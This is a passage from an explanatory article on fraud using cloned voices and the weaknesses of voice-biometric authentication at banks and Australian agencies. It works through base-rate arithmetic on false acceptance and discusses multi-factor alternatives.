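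The loss therefore isn't evidence about how often speaker verifiers fail. A verifier might not have prevented it either. If the bank had enrolled the lawyer's voice and checked the call, a good clone might have passed, and the match would have made the request seem more credible. The chairman could have checked the story by phoning the lawyer and the chief executive on numbers he already had, without having to judge the voice.

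Other frauds follow the same pattern. In 2025, according to Reuters, criminals used the cloned voice of an Italian minister to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which was later recovered. Il Post describes a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost $25 million. An employee doubted a message about a confidential transaction until a video call with a faked finance chief convinced him.

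Official advice to the public varies in how much it relies on people hearing the difference between a real voice and a clone. A fact sheet on AI fraud from Consob (2026), Italy's financial markets regulator, lists an unnatural intonation without pauses as a warning sign. That may catch poor clones, but the Fideuram chairman knew the lawyer and still believed the call. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO, 2026) introduced a better check for its own calls, an app feature that shows a notification within 30 seconds if a call really comes from the office. If none appears, people should hang up, however convincing the caller sounds.

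### Voice matching in late 2026

Voice matching is still used despite these incidents. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, last updated on 9 November 2026, offers callers a voiceprint and describes it as "secure, accurate and reliable". Customers enrol by saying "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. On later calls, they enter their customer number and repeat the phrase instead of giving a PIN or answering security questions.

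The agency says its system can detect when a caller is using a recording or pretending to be someone else. Cyber Daily quotes nearly the same assurance from the agency's website at the time of Evershed's test, when a clone got through. The agency may have improved its detectors since then, but it gives no error rates. It also says the voiceprint works with background noise, a cold or a changed accent, but a system that tolerates such changes may also be more likely to accept an imperfect clone. Everyone uses the same phrase, and anyone can read it online, so an attacker knows in advance what the clone has to say.

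In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (October 2026), banks explain how they try to limit the risk of someone using a cloned voice to gain unauthorised access.

Microsoft and Amazon have both withdrawn speaker recognition products. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for its Azure service, which Chen and colleagues, and later Wenger and colleagues, had fooled in experiments. Amazon announced that it would end support for Amazon Connect Voice ID, its call-centre product, on 20 May 2026.

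Microsoft gave no reason for these withdrawals in its notice, so they can't be taken as an admission that the technology is unsafe. Microsoft's *Pattern matching overview* shows that it retired intent recognition, which works out what a speaker wants to do, from the same speech service on the same day. The company may have been removing older features generally, which would explain the shared date at least as well as a security problem would.

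In an August notice, *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), Microsoft also announced voice biometrics for its call-centre software, with general availability planned for 15 September. The next day, a second notice gave the public preview date as 31 August. Microsoft says the feature will reduce fraud and staff costs. It includes one-time passwords and security questions, but Microsoft describes these as optional, so each organisation that buys the software still has to decide how much a voice match should count.

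### What a match is worth

Suppose a service receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them from impostors, and its false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 1%. It accepts one impostor and refuses 999 of the 99,900 genuine callers. If voice cloning raises the false acceptance rate to 50%, the service accepts 50 impostors and still refuses 999 genuine callers.

| | False acceptance 1% | False acceptance 50% |
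|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted | 1 | 50 |
| Impostors refused | 99 | 50 |
| Genuine callers refused | 999 | 999 |
| Impostors among accepted callers | 1 in 98,902 | 1 in 1,979 |
| Impostors among refused callers | 9.0% | 4.8% |

A false rejection rate of 1% is plausible for a working system. iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics* quotes an estimate that about 1% of customers can't authenticate on a typical system. Cyber Daily reports that 56,000 Centrelink calls each workday used voice verification in 2021–22, so refusing 1% of them would mean about 560 refusals a day.

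In both columns of the table, most refused callers are genuine, because genuine callers far outnumber impostors. A failed match is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to treat the caller as a criminal or lock the account permanently.

To find out how much a successful match should reassure the operator, compare the odds that a caller is an impostor before and after the match:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{false acceptance rate}}{1 - \text{false rejection rate}}$$

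When both error rates are 1%, the fraction is 0.01/0.99, so a match cuts the odds of an impostor by a factor of 99. If the system accepts impostors half the time, the fraction is 0.50/0.99, so a match only roughly halves the odds. The system reports "accepted" in both cases, but the result is about 50 times weaker as evidence in the second.

An operator could easily miss this change. Cloning doesn't affect how many genuine customers the system refuses, so complaints stay the same, and accepted calls rise by only 49 in nearly 99,000. The operator would have to learn of it from confirmed fraud cases, which may come to light weeks later, or from regular tests with current cloning tools.

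The 50% figure supposes a determined group of impostors. If only a share $c$ of them use clones that pass half the time, and the rest still pass 1% of the time, the overall rate is

$$0.50\,c + 0.01\,(1-c)$$

If a tenth of the impostors use clones, about six of the 100 get in. The share using clones can rise quickly, because a criminal who finds that cloning works on one bank can use it on every customer whose recordings and personal details are available. In the laboratory, clones made with the better tools passed even verifiers with strict thresholds more than half the time, so a 50% success rate isn't an extreme assumption for impostors who use those tools.

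### The operators' case and the critics' case

Operators have good reason to use voice matching, because callers have to prove their identity somehow and the alternatives are also poor. People forget PINs, and criminals can buy or guess the answers to security questions. Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* argues that relying less on passwords, PINs and questions reduces the risk of unauthorised access and identity theft. HSBC and Lloyds both reported significant falls in fraud after introducing voice ID.

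Neither bank's statement includes figures, and Computer Weekly reports that HSBC wouldn't comment on how secure the system had been since its introduction. A fall in phone fraud could also have other causes, such as new limits on transfers or criminals moving to other methods. But the fall does fit the left-hand column of the table. A criminal who phones with a stolen date of birth and speaks in his own voice will usually fail, so a verifier stops most criminals if most of them do that.

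Voice matching also saves time. At the ATO it cut the average inquiry's handling time by 48 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. That would save about 1,300 hours of work for every 100,000 calls, and callers would spend less time proving who they are. David Shoebridge, an Australian Greens senator, used the savings as an argument against the technology, telling Cyber Daily that the government's main aim was to cut its costs and that Centrelink's clients almost always suffered from such savings.

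Whether voice matching reduces fraud overall depends on what it replaces and how many impostors use clones. Suppose security questions let in 20 of 100 impostors. By the earlier formula, voice matching lets in fewer than 20 if under about 39% of impostors use clones, and more than 20 if the share is higher. Much of the disagreement between Lloyds and its critics arose because the bank was describing the fraud it had seen, which rarely involved cloning, while the critics were describing what anyone could now do. Both could be right in 2023, but the critics' argument gets stronger as cloning spreads.

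The same numbers give a rough limit on how much the saved time is worth. If staff time costs one cent a second, saving 48 seconds on each of 100,000 calls is worth €48,000. If every impostor uses a clone, voice matching lets in 50 instead of 20. The extra 30 successes outweigh the saving if they cost more than €1,600 each on average. For a service that only gives out opening hours and appointment times, the saving is probably much larger than the losses, but one fraudulent bank transfer can cost far more than €1,600.

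Critics also object that a customer can't replace a voice after someone has copied it. A bank can cancel a stolen card and issue a new PIN, but a cloned voice stays useful to a thief for as long as the customer's voice stays much the same. People give away samples of their voice whenever they speak in public, post a video or answer an unknown caller. This weakens an older argument, quoted in Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics improving Australian Taxation Office call center service*, that biometrics are hard to steal because they are "something you are". Voices were never secret, but it used to be hard to make a copied voice say new words, and cheap cloning has removed most of that protection.

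When someone's voice has been cloned, the remedy that works is to stop accepting that voice on their account. Services Australia lets customers delete their voiceprints at any time, after which nobody can use them to open the account, although the agency keeps the enrolment recording and may use it for security purposes. Enrolling again doesn't solve the problem. The ATO lets people delete a voiceprint and make a new one if their voice has changed, according to its *Privacy notice voice biometrics*, but the new voiceprint comes from the same person, so a clone that matched the old one will probably match it too. Changing the phrase doesn't help either, since a clone can say the new one.

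Rachel Tobac, who runs a company specialising in social engineering, told Vice that all organisations using voice authentication should switch to a more secure method such as multi-factor authentication. Vice thought most customers were probably still better off with voice ID while synthetic-voice fraud was rare, but that this might change for public figures with many good recordings online. That distinction was sensible in 2023, but fewer people fall on the safer side of it in 2026, since a few minutes of ordinary social media video may be enough to clone a voice.

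### What a match should be allowed to do

Relying on the voice alone is the most convenient option, but it leaves a service exposed to all the weaknesses of voice matching. The three tested services formally required more, but a customer number or date of birth adds almost nothing against a relative or a prepared criminal, so in practice the voice was the only real obstacle. A service could still reasonably rely on the voice alone when a successful impostor would learn or change very little. A voice match alone shouldn't give access to bank details, replacement cards or transfers, because the 50 impostors in the example would then have access to all of them.

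A stricter threshold or a countermeasure doesn't make this use safe, since some good clones would still get through. A limit of three attempts is easy to add and would help against imitators and poor clones, provided the service then sends the caller to another check instead of locking the account.

When a voice match is *one factor among several*, the caller must also pass an independent check. Suppose a service also sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, and 2% of impostors can get hold of it. If the two checks fail independently, the number of impostors who pass with cloned voices falls from 50 to one. But if 2% of genuine callers don't have their phone with them, the number of genuine callers refused rises from 999 to about 2,980, and the service will need a third way for them to prove who they are.

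But the checks aren't always independent. A fraudster who phones the customer and pretends to be the bank can record several minutes of speech and ask for the code in the same call. If half of the successful cloners could do that, 25 would still get in. A code the customer reads aloud therefore adds less protection to a voice match than a request the customer approves in the bank's app, which can also show the amount and the recipient.

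Official rules also favour using more than one factor. NIST's digital identity guidelines accept a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires at least two of three kinds of evidence for most electronic payments: something only the customer knows, something only the customer has, and something the customer is. The European Banking Authority counts voice recognition as the third kind. A date of birth doesn't qualify as something only the customer knows, so adding one to a voice match wouldn't meet the directive's requirement.

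Security depends on whether the service requires both the voice and the other factor or accepts either. Services Australia accepts a voiceprint in place of the PIN, so an attacker can choose whichever check is easier to pass. Adding the voice option therefore cannot make such an account harder to break into than it was with the PIN alone. It can still be more convenient, and it can be safer than security questions if it replaces them altogether.

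Enrolment needs the same care. A Centrelink customer without a PIN can record the phrase and then wait for a member of staff to confirm it. The staff member may ask for details of the customer's driving licence, bank account or latest payment. If an impostor answers these questions successfully once, the system will store the impostor's voice and accept it on every later call, so a voiceprint enrolled this way is no more secure than the questions it was meant to replace.

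Using the score as a *signal* avoids many of these problems. Every caller must pass the normal checks, and a poor match leads to additional ones. In the example with 1% errors, the service would examine 1,098 calls more closely, 99 of them from impostors. At three minutes each, this would take about 55 hours, much less than voice matching might save elsewhere. No genuine caller loses access because of a cold or a bad line. If half the impostors have clones that match, the signal misses those impostors, but they still have to pass the normal checks.

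For this to work, a good match mustn't make staff less careful. If agents skip their questions whenever the screen shows a match, the voice alone is once again enough to grant access. A service can prevent this by using the voice only to add checks. That gives up most of the 48 seconds saved per call, so operators who mainly want shorter calls may find this option unattractive.

Microsoft promotes a system that estimates the risk of fraud by combining how callers sound, how they behave and what they say with non-biometric factors. In principle, this can make a cloned voice less useful, since copying the victim's voice doesn't copy their phone or usual behaviour. The benefit depends on how independent the signals are, because scores computed from the same recording may all fail when that recording is a clone.

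Stored voices can also help detect known fraudsters. According to its privacy notice, the ATO sometimes creates voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. A match to a suspected fraudster deserves attention, but it shouldn't be enough to refuse a taxpayer, because false matches become more common as the list of stored voices grows. A fraudster on the list may also avoid a match by using a clone of somebody else's voice.

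Personalisation on a smart speaker is the easiest use of voice matching to justify. A wrong playlist is only a nuisance, so a verifier with a 5% error rate may be good enough. But products gain new functions after people have enrolled, and the voice match that once chose a playlist may later open a calendar, read out messages, approve purchases or unlock a door. Each new function needs its own assessment of what a stranger, a child or a recording could do with it. Functions that spend money or unlock doors also need a confirmation that doesn't come through the microphone.
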